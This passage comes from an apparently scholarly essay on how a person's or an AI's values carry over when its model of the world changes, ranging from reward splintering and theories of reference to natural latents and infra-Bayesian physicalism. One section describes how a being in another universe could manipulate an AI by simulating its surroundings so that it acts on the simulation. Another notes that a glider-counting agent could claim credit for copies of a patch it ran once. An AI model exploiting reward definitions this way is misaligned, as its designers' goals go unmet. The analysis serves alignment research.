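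His formal definition starts with a model that has a set of features, a set of situations in which it works, and probabilities. A refinement is a better model that covers at least the same situations, usually with more features. To carry a reward function over to the refinement, we need a new one that assigns the same rewards in the old situations, and usually many functions do. The reward splinters if several natural candidates of these assign different rewards in new situations.

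Suppose a machine earns a point for every red object, and everything it has seen is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg. A finer model also includes texture. Counting red objects, counting smooth objects and averaging the two counts all give the same total. Then a furry red cube arrives, and the three rules give it 1, 0 and 0.5, so the machine has to choose between them. New features don't always force this choice. If no furry red cubes ever turned up, the machine could learn all about texture and the three rules would still agree.

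The order in which an agent learns can also make a difference. If the machine sees only colour and moves to a place with red eggs and blue cubes, it will go on counting red objects. If it later learns to see shape, counting red objects still seems the obvious continuation. But if it had learned about shape before it moved, it would not have known whether to count red objects or cubes. Armstrong concludes that an agent should compare each new model with the situations in which it originally learned its reward, and not just with its latest translation. When the possible continuations disagree, it should act cautiously or ask someone.

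The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Without it, every new object would splinter the reward, because one can always invent a rule that counts every red object except one particular cube. Armstrong excludes such rules by asking for simple translations, but he doesn't settle how to measure simplicity or how much error to accept.

The woman with depression tests both de Blanc's and Kosoy's proposals. Suppose her utility is 1 if she has recovered and 0 if she is depressed, and a treatment restores her sleep but not her mood. De Blanc's method compares this new condition with the two old ones by how it behaves. If people in this condition mostly behave like people who have recovered, the map might match it to "recovered" with probability 0.8, giving it a utility of 0.8. It would do so even if her low mood was the only thing she minded.

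In Kosoy's model, each hypothesis specifies whether the condition counts as depression. If she assigns a probability of 0.6 to the hypotheses on which it does, her expected utility is 0.4. More facts about sleep and mood won't change this number, but evidence about her concept of depression could, for instance if the ontological model includes how she describes herself when she is depressed.

When an old state simply divides in two, and de Blanc's map sends both parts back to it, both parts get the old utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, allow the parts to differ. They use Jeffrey's theory. Suppose a person divides an option *A* into two more specific versions with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and let *q* be the probability of the first version given *A*. Before the person has thought about it, their utility for *A* should satisfy

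*U*(*A*) = E[*q* · *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *u*₂],

where the expectation covers all the ways their reflection might turn out. Someone who expects *A* to look worse on closer inspection should already give it a lower utility.

In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and consider dividing it. Suppose the arborist gives half the orange a utility of 5. She then realises that a share could be the seeds, worth 9 to her because she wants to grow the tree, or the rind, worth 1. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 5, but she can now ask for the seeds, and the baker agrees because he wants the rind for pastries. London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has a positive expected value for a single agent if reflecting doesn't itself lower the agent's utility and the agent thinks it might reveal a difference.

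The gain comes from being able to choose between the versions. If a treatment restores either sleep or mood at random, the woman's knowing which she prefers doesn't help her get it. The equation also doesn't determine which version is better, since 1 for the seeds and 9 for the rind would satisfy it just as well. And it applies only if the person keeps the old concept and divides it, so it can't help the patient in 1700 who has to give up the humours altogether.

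Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a case in which the translation does determine the weights. In their model, a person values a history *h* by its features:

*G*(*h*) = Σ *λ*ᵢ(*h*) · *R*ᵢ,

where *λ*ᵢ(*h*) is the strength of feature *i* in the history and *R*ᵢ is how much the person likes that feature. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. If we know how much of each feature she finds in each story, there is only one solution: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

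The person's values carry over to another model if a linear function maps that model's features to the person's. Suppose that what the woman calls depression is 0.4 times poor sleep plus 0.6 times low mood, and that she gives it a value of −10. In the clinician's terms, poor sleep is then worth −4 and low mood −6, so a treatment that fixes only her sleep raises her utility from −10 to −6.

The same function must also translate her beliefs. A programmer who praises code without noticing its security hole does not like security holes, just as the man with the secretly rich aunt does not like giving money to the rich. Lang and Forré have proposed, but not tried, looking for suitable translations in the internal representations of large AI models. Other researchers have used linear methods to extract recognisable concepts from such representations.

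Many concepts are not weighted sums. Suppose the woman counts as depressed only if she has at least three of the five symptoms. One symptom alone makes no difference, so each would need a weight of zero, but then all five together would make no difference either. A linear translation would need extra features in the clinician's model, such as one for each of the 32 combinations of symptoms.

### A ghost with no counterpart

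The widower in the earlier example wants his dead wife's ghost to be happy. Suppose he believes she is happy when he burns incense and unhappy when he doesn't. His old model has two states, "smoke in the room and a happy ghost" and "clear air and an unhappy ghost". He then comes to believe there are no ghosts, and his new model has the states "smoke" and "clear air".

The two models have the same structure, and de Blanc's method doesn't use the names of states, so it matches smoke to the happy ghost with no error. By the resulting utility function, the widower should keep buying incense, which has the same utility as before. He might want to do that in her memory, but he might also feel that the incense has lost its point. The method can't distinguish these reactions, because the loss of the ghost counts only as a change of label.

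The result would be different if he tried to please her by silent prayer that had no other effect. The old model has two states that look the same to him, one with a happy ghost and one with an unhappy ghost, and the new model has only one state. Let *p* be the probability that the map matches this state to the happy ghost. The old model predicts a happy ghost after prayer and an unhappy one otherwise, so the total divergence is 2 · ln(1/*p*) + 2 · ln(1/(1 − *p*)), which is smallest at *p* = 1/2. His utility is then 1/2 whether he prays or not, so his wish to please her no longer affects what he does.

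That may be the right outcome for someone who only wanted her to be happy if she still existed. It would be a disaster for Demski's community, who justified nearly all their values by their ancestors' ghosts and could end up indifferent to almost everything. Wentworth hopes for a method that reports an error when a concept has no counterpart, instead of returning a wrong answer. De Blanc's total could sometimes serve as a warning. With silent prayer it is 4 · ln 2, or about 2.8, at best, but with incense it is zero and would give no warning.

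In Kosoy's model, the outcome depends on whether the ontological model has a state in which there is no ghost. If it does, the widower has a reward for that state, and hypotheses without ghosts cause no difficulty. If it doesn't, every hypothesis has to include a mood for the ghost, and he can never conclude that she isn't there, only that her mood affects nothing else. Most people who believe in ghosts can imagine being wrong, so it seems fair to include the extra state. It is less clear how to add such a state for assumptions that nobody thinks to question. Before Einstein, hardly anyone who wanted two things to happen at the same moment had a preference about what should happen if "the same moment" wasn't the same for everyone.

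Lang and Forré's model separates the world from the widower's beliefs about it. If there are no ghosts, the feature "happy ghost" has a strength of zero in every possible history, so it adds nothing to how good any history really is. But when he hears the stairs creak, he may believe the feature is present and report that things are going well. A model of both the world and his reports therefore needs this feature, even though its strength is always zero.

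## When a concept has a counterpart in the world

A father who wants his daughter to have clean water can still want it after he learns that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. His concept and the chemist's apply to the same stuff, so a helper who thinks in chemical terms can still bring what he asked for. Someone who wishes for a happy ghost has a concept that applies to nothing in the world. Theories of reference try to explain this difference by explaining how words and thoughts come to stand for particular things, and one can also use them to ask what a person wanted.

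### What "water" refers to

On a descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. For "water" this might be "the clear, tasteless liquid that falls as rain and quenches thirst". Someone who wants water then wants whatever fits that description.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed causal theories of reference in the 1970s. On Putnam's version, somebody points to a glass and calls the liquid in it water. From then on, the word covers any liquid of the same kind as most of what people in that community have called water. Speakers don't need to know what makes two liquids the same kind, and scientists may take centuries to find out.

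Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth could have exactly the same thoughts and sensations, but Putnam argues that the woman's word "water" would refer to H₂O and her duplicate's to XYZ. If wants work the same way, the two women want different things even though their models of the world are identical. A person's model would then not fully determine what their utility depends on.

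Suppose the woman visits Twin Earth, asks for water and gets a glass of XYZ. On the causal theory, she hasn't received what she asked for. But she would hardly complain, even after learning that it wasn't H2O, because she was thirsty and XYZ quenches thirst too. A bride who asked for a gold ring and got one that only looked like gold probably would complain. "Water" and "gold" refer in the same way on Putnam's theory, so the difference has to come from what each woman wanted the substance for. A helper who knows what a person's words refer to still has to find out which of them describe what the person wants.

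For Putnam, whether two samples are the same liquid depends on which of their properties are important, and that depends on people's interests, so XYZ can count as water in some contexts. Kripke's stricter view implies that nothing could be water without being H₂O. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Putnam later distanced himself from this claim, and without it his theory can't support his verdict about Twin Earth. If that is right, the thirsty visitor may not be misusing the word when she calls XYZ water.

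The causal theory does better when people know little about what they want. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were the same. But if he had wanted to save the elms in a park, a gardener who saved the beeches instead would not have done what he wanted. Like most speakers, he relied on experts to know which trees the word "elm" refers to.

People can also be wrong about whether they have got what they wanted. King Hiero of Syracuse is supposed to have asked Archimedes whether a crown was pure gold. Suppose the metal passed every test the Greeks had but wasn't gold. Putnam argues that if someone had shown Archimedes further experiments in which the metal behaved differently from other pieces of gold, he would have come to doubt that it was gold. Hiero would presumably have concluded that he hadn't got what he wanted.

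### Two minerals and no phlogiston

A concept can also turn out to have two counterparts. Longy recounts in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that "jade" was used like the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s but now applies to two minerals. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron.

Suppose a woman in 1850 wanted a jade bangle because her grandmother had worn jade. Her grandmother's jade was nephrite, but the jeweller sold her jadeite. The descriptive theory implies that she got what she wanted, since both stones are hard, smooth and green. On the causal theory, it depends on which stones count as the samples. She got the wrong stone if the samples are her family's own pieces, but either mineral will do if they are everything the trade called jade. Putnam takes the second view of the word and holds that there are two kinds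 of jade. Longy concludes that we need to distinguish scientific kinds from common ones, but neither conclusion settles whether this woman would have minded getting jadeite.

Putnam points out that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turn out to have a common cause, while typical cases of others share only a cluster of symptoms. Being cured of a disease with a common cause means being rid of that cause. For the other diseases, perhaps including depression, the patient has to rely on a description to say what being cured means.

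Phlogiston is a harder case. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released it, but nothing fits that description, because burning usually means combining with oxygen. The causal theory doesn't help either, since nobody ever had a sample. Pointing at a flame and saying "that's phlogiston" wouldn't be enough, because on Putnam's account a word doesn't come to refer to something pointed at by mistake. If you point at a glass of gin in the belief that it is water, you don't mean "water" to cover gin. Likewise, if someone who wants a ghost to be happy mistakes moonlight on a curtain for the ghost, they don't then want the curtain to be happy.

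Other words from the same false theory did have counterparts. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley made a gas in which candles burned brightly, breathed some, and enjoyed it. He called it "dephlogisticated air". No gas fits that description, because there was no phlogiston to remove, but the sample he had named was oxygen. A modern chemist could give him more of that gas, but couldn't give him any phlogiston.

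*Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) lists phlogiston and the aether alongside witches and ghosts as categories whose status is controversial. The case of Priestley's gas suggests that someone trying to satisfy a want should consider such words one at a time, because a false theory can contain some concepts that refer to something real and others that don't.

### A whole life in a simulation

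Suppose a woman has always lived in a simulation and wants the oak outside her window to survive. Everything she has ever called an oak was a simulated oak, so on a causal theory of reference, her word "oak" refers to simulated oaks. If the simulated oak outside her window survives, she gets what she wanted.

Chalmers's *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2005) defends a similar conclusion about belief, arguing that a brain that has always been in a vat has largely correct beliefs about its world. On this view, if we are in a simulation, tables and trees still exist, but they ultimately consist of computation, and beings outside our space and time created them. Godfrey-Smith's *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), a reply to Chalmers's later book *Reality+*, argues that we shouldn't take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. But the example can show what a want is about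 even if nobody is in that position.

The argument doesn't cover Nozick's customers, who enter the machine as adults. A man who learned the word "oak" from wooden trees and plugs in at thirty is wrong when he thinks he is planting one. This gives him a reason not to plug in that a lifelong inhabitant wouldn't have, and it offers another explanation of why De Brigard's respondents, who imagined having been in the machine all along, so often chose to stay. However, if the man stays for fifty years, most of what he has called oaks will be simulated, and his word may come to refer to those. His wish to plant an oak would then come true without any change in the garden or in how things seem to him. It is hard to believe that this gives him what he wanted at thirty.

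Gaultier (2023) raises a difficulty about people who want to understand reality. If Chalmers's reasons show that the ordinary beliefs of a brain in a vat are true, Gaultier suggests, they also show that its beliefs about the fundamental nature of things are true. Yet the brain could still be ignorant of that nature. A physicist in a simulation who wanted to understand what matter is might have only true beliefs about it and still not understand it.

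The argument is also less convincing for people than for trees. Suppose the woman wants her husband to be happy, and the simulation produces his behaviour without any feelings. She knows what happiness is from her own case and wants him to feel it too, so her desire isn't satisfied, even though she has always used the word "happy" for simulated husbands.

### Variables that any good model must contain

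Theories of reference begin with a person's words, but a newer mathematical approach begins with models. Its aim is to determine when one agent can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model, even without knowing what that model contains.

The difficulty is that two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables. Psychologists, for example, use factor analysis to explain test scores by hidden factors such as verbal ability. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that such a factor is only shorthand for correlations between tests. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, explains that the factors remain partly undetermined even when we know how many there are and the usual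 conditions are met.

Suppose children's test scores account for half the variance in their verbal ability. If we keep the part of verbal ability that the scores predict and reverse the sign of the rest, we get another variable that explains the scores equally well. The correlation between the two versions is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Parents who want their child's verbal ability to improve could see one version rise while the other stayed the same.

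Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions that rule this out. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observable parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone determines Λ, and so does *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any small region of the container, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about how particles move in one region from how they move in a distant one.

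Suppose Alice and Bob have models with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents divide the world into the same two parts, assign the same probabilities to their observations of those parts, and have latents that satisfy mediation. They prove that, under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

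The proof is short. If each part of the world determines Alice's latent, the two parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must also determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, or *X*₂. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, each part must determine hers by itself.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose Bob's latent violates mediation by at most *ε*(med) bits, and each part leaves at most *ε*(red) bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then Bob's latent leaves at most *ε*(med) + 2*ε*(red) bits of uncertainty about hers.

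### Two batches of a thousand flips

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Bob's latent is the coin's bias. It satisfies mediation exactly, because once he knows the bias, he can learn nothing more about one batch from the other.

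Carol's latent is the winning side in the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second nearly does, because the same side usually wins both times. Different sides win mostly when the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of a half. Such coins make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and the winner is nearly a toss-up for them, which suggests an error of about 0.06 bits (the exact figure is 0.058). The theorem therefore allows at most 0 + 2 · 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the winner once Bob knows the bias. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

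If Carol wants a coin that favours heads, Bob can therefore understand her, even though he thinks only about biases. But Carol can't tell from the winning side whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, so if Bob wants a coin with a bias of 0.9, her note of the winner is no use to him. Her latent fails mediation because scores of 900 to 100 and 510 to 490 have the same winner but support different predictions about the second batch.

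The error is also an average over all the coins Carol might have. Nearly all of it comes from coins close to fair, where the translation is almost worthless. As with de Blanc's map, a small average error is little protection if a helper chooses the coin.

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser kind of natural latent. Suppose cold fogs a bathroom mirror and gives people goose bumps at about the same temperatures. You can't work out the exact temperature from either sign, but once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about it by checking your skin. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever such a latent exists, so does one that each sign nearly determines. In this example, that latent would be whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror. The proof contained an invalid step, but a year later Lorell published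 a new proof, which a computer has checked.

In the new proof, the stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's, and others have since reduced that factor to 96. If the looser latent's error is 0.001 bits, the original factor limits the stricter one's error to 1.77 bits. That limit is useless for a yes-or-no variable, whose uncertainty never exceeds 1 bit. The new factor lowers the limit to 0.096 bits, and numerical experiments suggest the true factor is close to 2. Even with no error, if someone wants the bathroom at exactly 19 degrees, the proof would guarantee a counterpart only for "cold enough to fog the mirror", not for the exact temperature.

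### Friends, chairs and dignity

The example of the friend who vanished ten years ago shows how natural latents could apply to values. Let *X*₁ be a person's body and *X*₂ their memories of childhood. Usually either is enough to identify the friend, and the friend's identity explains why this body goes with these memories. "My friend" is then close to a natural latent, and any model that explains the connection must contain the same information, even if it describes people in terms of cells or particles.

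But if the friend has lost all memory of earlier life, the body and the memories suggest different answers. Redundancy then fails, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The person's own concept also had no settled answer in this case.

Most of the examples in this research are easier cases than friends. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, criticizes the research for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins as examples and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes eight concepts to try the mathematics on: the category of balls, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs, a dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. The list is for later work, and the post doesn't report any results.

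One reader of the post doubts that even "chair" is natural, because what stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have in common is that one person can sit on them. A creature that never sat down would have little use for the concept. Another reader, asking about honesty, notes that ant traps deceive ants into carrying poison home, yet few people would call someone who sets one dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as something we communicate with. A much more intelligent agent might think of people the same way. A third reader adds that calling something dishonest already implies that it is bad, so a description of behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether the word applies.

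Dignity has similar problems. Suppose a daughter wants her father to be treated with dignity in hospital. She might look at how the nurses speak to him and whether they draw the curtain before they wash him. In a good hospital the two go together, but nurses can also speak politely to a man and leave the curtain open. If neither sign determines whether he is treated with dignity, the concept isn't natural over those two parts. A nurse from the same town might still understand the daughter perfectly, because a concept that fails the conditions loses only the guarantee that *every* suitable model contains a counterpart.

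Adragna objects that there are too many natural latents. Some dogs in a collection might be grey with three legs, and these share information that the other dogs lack. Ten dogs can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each group may have its own latent. For any fixed choice of parts, the latent is essentially unique, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows for the approximate case. But someone has to choose the parts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on them.

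The agents also have to make the same predictions about those parts, though they can disagree about everything else. The patient in 1700 and a modern doctor disagree about what bleeding does. If they agree about how often a hot forehead occurs with a racing pulse, "fever" might translate between them even though "humours out of balance" does not. A helper's own actions can disrupt even this limited agreement. For example, a drug that slows the pulse without lowering the temperature breaks the correlation that made "fever" easy to translate.

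### What learned models contain

Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be nearly impossible if they didn't already divide up the world much as the adults around them do. Different neural networks also tend to develop similar internal representations.

Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that this always happens for one simple class of networks. Two deep linear networks of different sizes, trained on different data by the usual method, learn the same representation up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, so the agreement comes from which solutions training reaches. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down. Even when networks learn the same representation, it may differ from the one people have.

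Language models provide some evidence of agreement with people. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined two early models, BERT and ELMo, without specifying in advance which categories to look for. It found that they distinguished names of persons from other names, and also made distinctions outside the standard categories, such as one between large and small numbers. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (February 2026) reported thousands of concepts that the company's model had never been explicitly trained to learn. One covered the word for "you" in six languages, and another covered broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages lack words for many of the concepts that models use, and proposes inventing new words for them.

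Researchers may find a concept in a model without being able to change it separately from other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a model's internal activity into features and compared those features with known concepts. A feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees only that Bob's variables determine Alice's. The function connecting them could be complicated.

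There is also no accepted test for whether a machine has a concept. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that researchers have long asked the same question about animals and infants. Researchers can fairly easily check whether a model groups names of people together, because people mostly agree on which words are names. For beauty and dignity, they would first have to decide whose judgments to compare the model with.

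### When there is no counterpart

A concept can have a counterpart in the theorem's sense without having one that the person cares about. Suppose a farmer believes that a witch's curse makes her cows sick and their milk sour. "Cursed" explains why the two go together, and she can tell from either one that the herd is cursed. A vet expects the same sick cows and sour milk but attributes them to an infection. By the theorem, the vet's model determines whether the herd is "cursed". If the farmer wants healthy cows, antibiotics will give her what she wants. If she also minds that a neighbour hates her enough to curse her, nothing in the vet's model corresponds to that hatred.

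Someone in the farmer's position can drop the wish, look for a substitute, or leave it undefined. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, a page from an online encyclopedia, argues for keeping as much of the original wish as possible. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The page recommends that they value the moving particles as they valued heat, since that is what heat turned out to be, rather than despair that there is "really" no heat in the universe. They may feel nothing at the thought of moving particles, but only because their feelings evolved to respond to a different picture of heat.

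Arbital presents this as advice, not as a requirement of reason. A person who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent. The advice is for people who haven't decided yet, and it appeals because giving up everything one values would be an odd response to the world being made of parts.

In that example, heat has a counterpart. Suppose instead that the people believed that what is good about warmth is a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist. They could value the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital prefers to go back to the feeling they had before they heard of caloric and attach it to whatever actually makes things warm, which is moving particles. The two substitutes correspond roughly to the two theories of reference, since electricity better fits the description of an invisible fluid, but moving particles caused the original feeling.

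Going back works less well when a false belief helped to create the value. Arbital notes that Christian theology, including the belief that God created all souls equal, was important in turning people against slavery. Someone who lost that belief and discarded every conviction that had depended on it might stop believing that slavery is wrong. Arbital also gives the example of aliens whose sense of right and wrong has always been a feeling that they should obey an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they learn that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feeling to go back to, but they might accept a queen who knows a great deal.

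The remaining option is to treat the wish as undefined, as Wentworth does with wishes about ghosts. This is harmless if the wish would be undefined whatever the person did, but it causes problems when the person isn't sure whether the thing exists.

Suppose a woman is considering paying for a mass for her dead father's soul. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people have souls, and if they do, the mass is worth 20 to her. If she would drop the wish in a world without souls, the mass has an expected value of 0.05 · 20 = 1. If she would instead value the mass at 4 in that world because it honours her father's memory, its expected value is 1 + 0.95 · 4 = 4.8. But if her wish is undefined in a world without souls, there is no number to multiply by 0.95. She can't ignore that case either, because she would then value the mass at 20, as if she were certain that her father had a soul.

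She may not need an exact number. If she can say only that the mass would be worth between 0 and 4 to her if souls don't exist, its expected value is between 1 and 4.8. She should pay for it if it costs her the equivalent of 0.5 and refuse if it costs 6. At a cost of 2, the answer depends on what she would want in a world without souls, and on whether she or someone else decides that.

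## Computations that the world runs

The woman who is thinking of paying for a mass can't assign it a value, because her wish concerns a soul and the world may not contain one. In November 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a domain for utility in which every such wish would have a value, whatever the world contains. In their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, utility depends on which computations the world runs. A world of classical atoms and a world of quantum fields have no physical states in common, but we can ask of either one whether anything in it ever computes 7 × 9.

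On this view, a selfish agent cares about runs of its own program. An agent that wants diamonds cares about programs that simulate the physics it uses to define "diamond". Kosoy and Appel think people are similar, because most of what we value involves other people, and our brains contain an implicit "theory of people" that could in principle be written as a program. If a mind is a program, the woman wants the world to keep running her father's program, and her utility function also assigns a value to the case where nothing runs it.

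### Why not map physics onto what the agent values?

A more obvious solution is to give every hypothesis about physics a map into the states the agent cares about, as in Kosoy's ontological model. Kosoy and Appel argue that, with such maps, an agent that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of length, as AIXI does, penalizes absurd hypotheses too little.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to explain how to find paperclips among quantum fields. The hypothesis that electromagnetism will change strength as soon as all paperclips are red would normally need those 1,000 bits just to specify when the change happens, so its weight would be negligible. But if every hypothesis already includes a map that finds paperclips, the exception may take only 20 more bits. Those bits reduce the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million, which may not be enough for an agent with a lot at stake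 to ignore it. AIXI has a similar problem with its camera. Its hypotheses already have to predict pixels, so adding that the laws of physics change when someone throws a towel over the lens needs few extra bits.

The maps also make it easier to deceive the agent with a simulation. A powerful being in another universe that wanted to control an AI in ours could simulate the AI's surroundings and record the paperclips in a format so simple that 100 bits are enough to find them. If the hypothesis that the AI is in the simulation were otherwise as long as the true one, the AI would give it 2⁹⁰⁰ times as much weight. The being could then make the simulation depart from our world whenever it chose, and the AI would act on what it expected to happen in the simulation.

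Without maps, the simulator loses this advantage, though Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks would still be possible. These are good reasons not to build an AI with such maps, but much weaker reasons to think that people value computations, because people may not weigh hypotheses by their length.

### Answer sheets

Let *R* be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of outputs. The set Γ = Σᴿ contains every way of assigning one output to each program. If there are two programs and each outputs yes or no, Γ has four elements. One of them assigns every program its actual output, but an agent with limited time won't know which.

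Let *α* be the set of answer sheets that are consistent with the physical world. If every sheet in *α* has the same answer for a program, the world runs that program. Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains this with 7 × 9. If *α* contains one sheet with the answer 16 and another with 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer. Nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or worked it out in their head, and no 7 by 9 grid of objects has ever existed. If every sheet in *α* has the answer 63, something in the world depends on it.

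In one intermediate case, *α* contains only the sheets "yes, yes" and "no, no". Something in the world then depends on whether the two programs agree, but nothing depends on what either of them outputs.

Kosoy and Appel write goals as losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A loss function *L*(*y*, *α*) depends on the correct sheet *y* and on the set *α*, which must contain *y*. With four sheets, there are 4 · 8 = 32 such pairs.

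Including *y* lets a utility function represent hopes about mathematics. A woman may hope that 13,872,901,381 is prime because she has made a bet with herself and told nobody. A utility function over physical configurations cannot easily represent her hope, because the number is prime in every configuration or in none.

The pair (*y*, *α*) doesn't refer to atoms, fields or sensors, so a person and a helper with different senses can have the same loss function. As Ogren points out, it is hard even to define "the same goal" for two agents if each agent's goal concerns its own observations.

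### From physics to programs

An agent still has to derive beliefs about *α* from its beliefs about physics. On a common account of computation, described in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022), a physical process carries out a computation if some interpretation map matches its steps to those of the computation. With a contrived enough map, almost anything could qualify. Putnam and John Searle both used this to argue that a rock or a wall would count as running nearly any program.

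Kosoy and Appel instead ask whether anything physical would have been different if the program's output had been different. Their *bridge transform* takes a joint belief about programs' outputs and physical states, and produces a belief about which programs the world runs. For example, a claim might say that a program outputs 0, a certain light is red, and nothing in the world depends on the output. The test changes the output to 1 and keeps the light red. The claim passes only if the agent's beliefs also allow that combination, with at least the same probability.

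Suppose there is just one program, with two possible outputs, and the agent has these beliefs about the light:

| | Probability of red | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|
| **If the output is 0** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **If the output is 1** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the light doesn't depend on the program, any red that occurs with output 0 would also have occurred with output 1. But red has a probability of only 0.3 with output 1, so red without any dependence on the program can have a probability of at most 0.3. For green the limit is 0.2. The probability that the world does *not* run the program is therefore at most

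min(0.8, 0.3) + min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.5.

This is the overlap between the two distributions. A light with these probabilities could ignore the program half the time, coming up red with probability 0.6. The other half of the time, it could show red when the program outputs 0 and green when it outputs 1. If the two rows were identical, the overlap would be 1 and the world might not run the program at all. If one output always gave red and the other always gave green, the overlap would be 0 and the world would certainly run it.

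The overlap is only an upper limit. No matter how little the light depends on the program, the bridge transform leaves open the possibility that the world runs it, because a closer look at the physics might reveal a small feature that depends on the program's output.

The agent also has to be uncertain about the output. If it is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, every sheet it considers has the same answer, so the world automatically counts as running 2 + 2. The theory uses infra-Bayesianism because this uncertainty must not reduce to a single probability. In episode 14 of the research podcast *AXRP* (2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world is always in this position, because it can't contain a complete description of something larger than itself.

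An agent with several hypotheses about physics applies the bridge transform to each one, discards the physical states, and only then averages the results. The order matters because the light might show the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The world runs the program in both cases, but averaging first would give a light that seems unrelated to it. If the agent gives probability 0.6 to a quantum hypothesis and 0.4 to a classical one, and a plan has worst-case losses of 2 and 5 under them, the plan's loss is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 5 = 3.2. The agent can calculate this without translating quantum states into classical ones.

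One worry is that whether the world runs a program seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned a fact is a physical thing whose state depends on that fact. A second agent that knows the first is rational should therefore agree that the fact has affected the world. They would like to prove that physicalist agents agree in general, but haven't done so. Without such a proof, a person and a helper could have the same loss function and still disagree about which programs are running.

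### Gliders, diamonds and selfishness

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on an infinite grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. To write "maximise gliders" as a loss, we can start with a function *l*(*g*) that is lower the more gliders there are in *g*, a complete history of the grid.

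The world can run only a finite part of such a history, on a laptop or with counters on a board. A part *h* counts as run if it includes every earlier cell that could have affected the cells in it, and if all the sheets in *α* agree that the rules lead from its earlier states to its later ones. The loss is then

*L*(*α*) = minₕ max₉ *l*(*g*), where *h* runs over the parts that count, and *g* over the complete histories that contain *h*.

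So the agent gets credit for the best part the world has run, and assumes the worst about the rest of the grid.

Taken literally, this definition implies that a patch the world has run once would also fit anywhere else on the grid, because the rules are the same everywhere. An agent that valued only the number of gliders could run one small patch and get credit for a thousand copies of it side by side. To avoid this, a designer could reward the agent for how long gliders last.

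The same applies to diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the rules of Life. One could define diamond by its hardness and chemistry or by its molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others, like the definitions of water on Twin Earth. Kosoy and Appel hold that neither is the right one and the designer has to choose. They leave open how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

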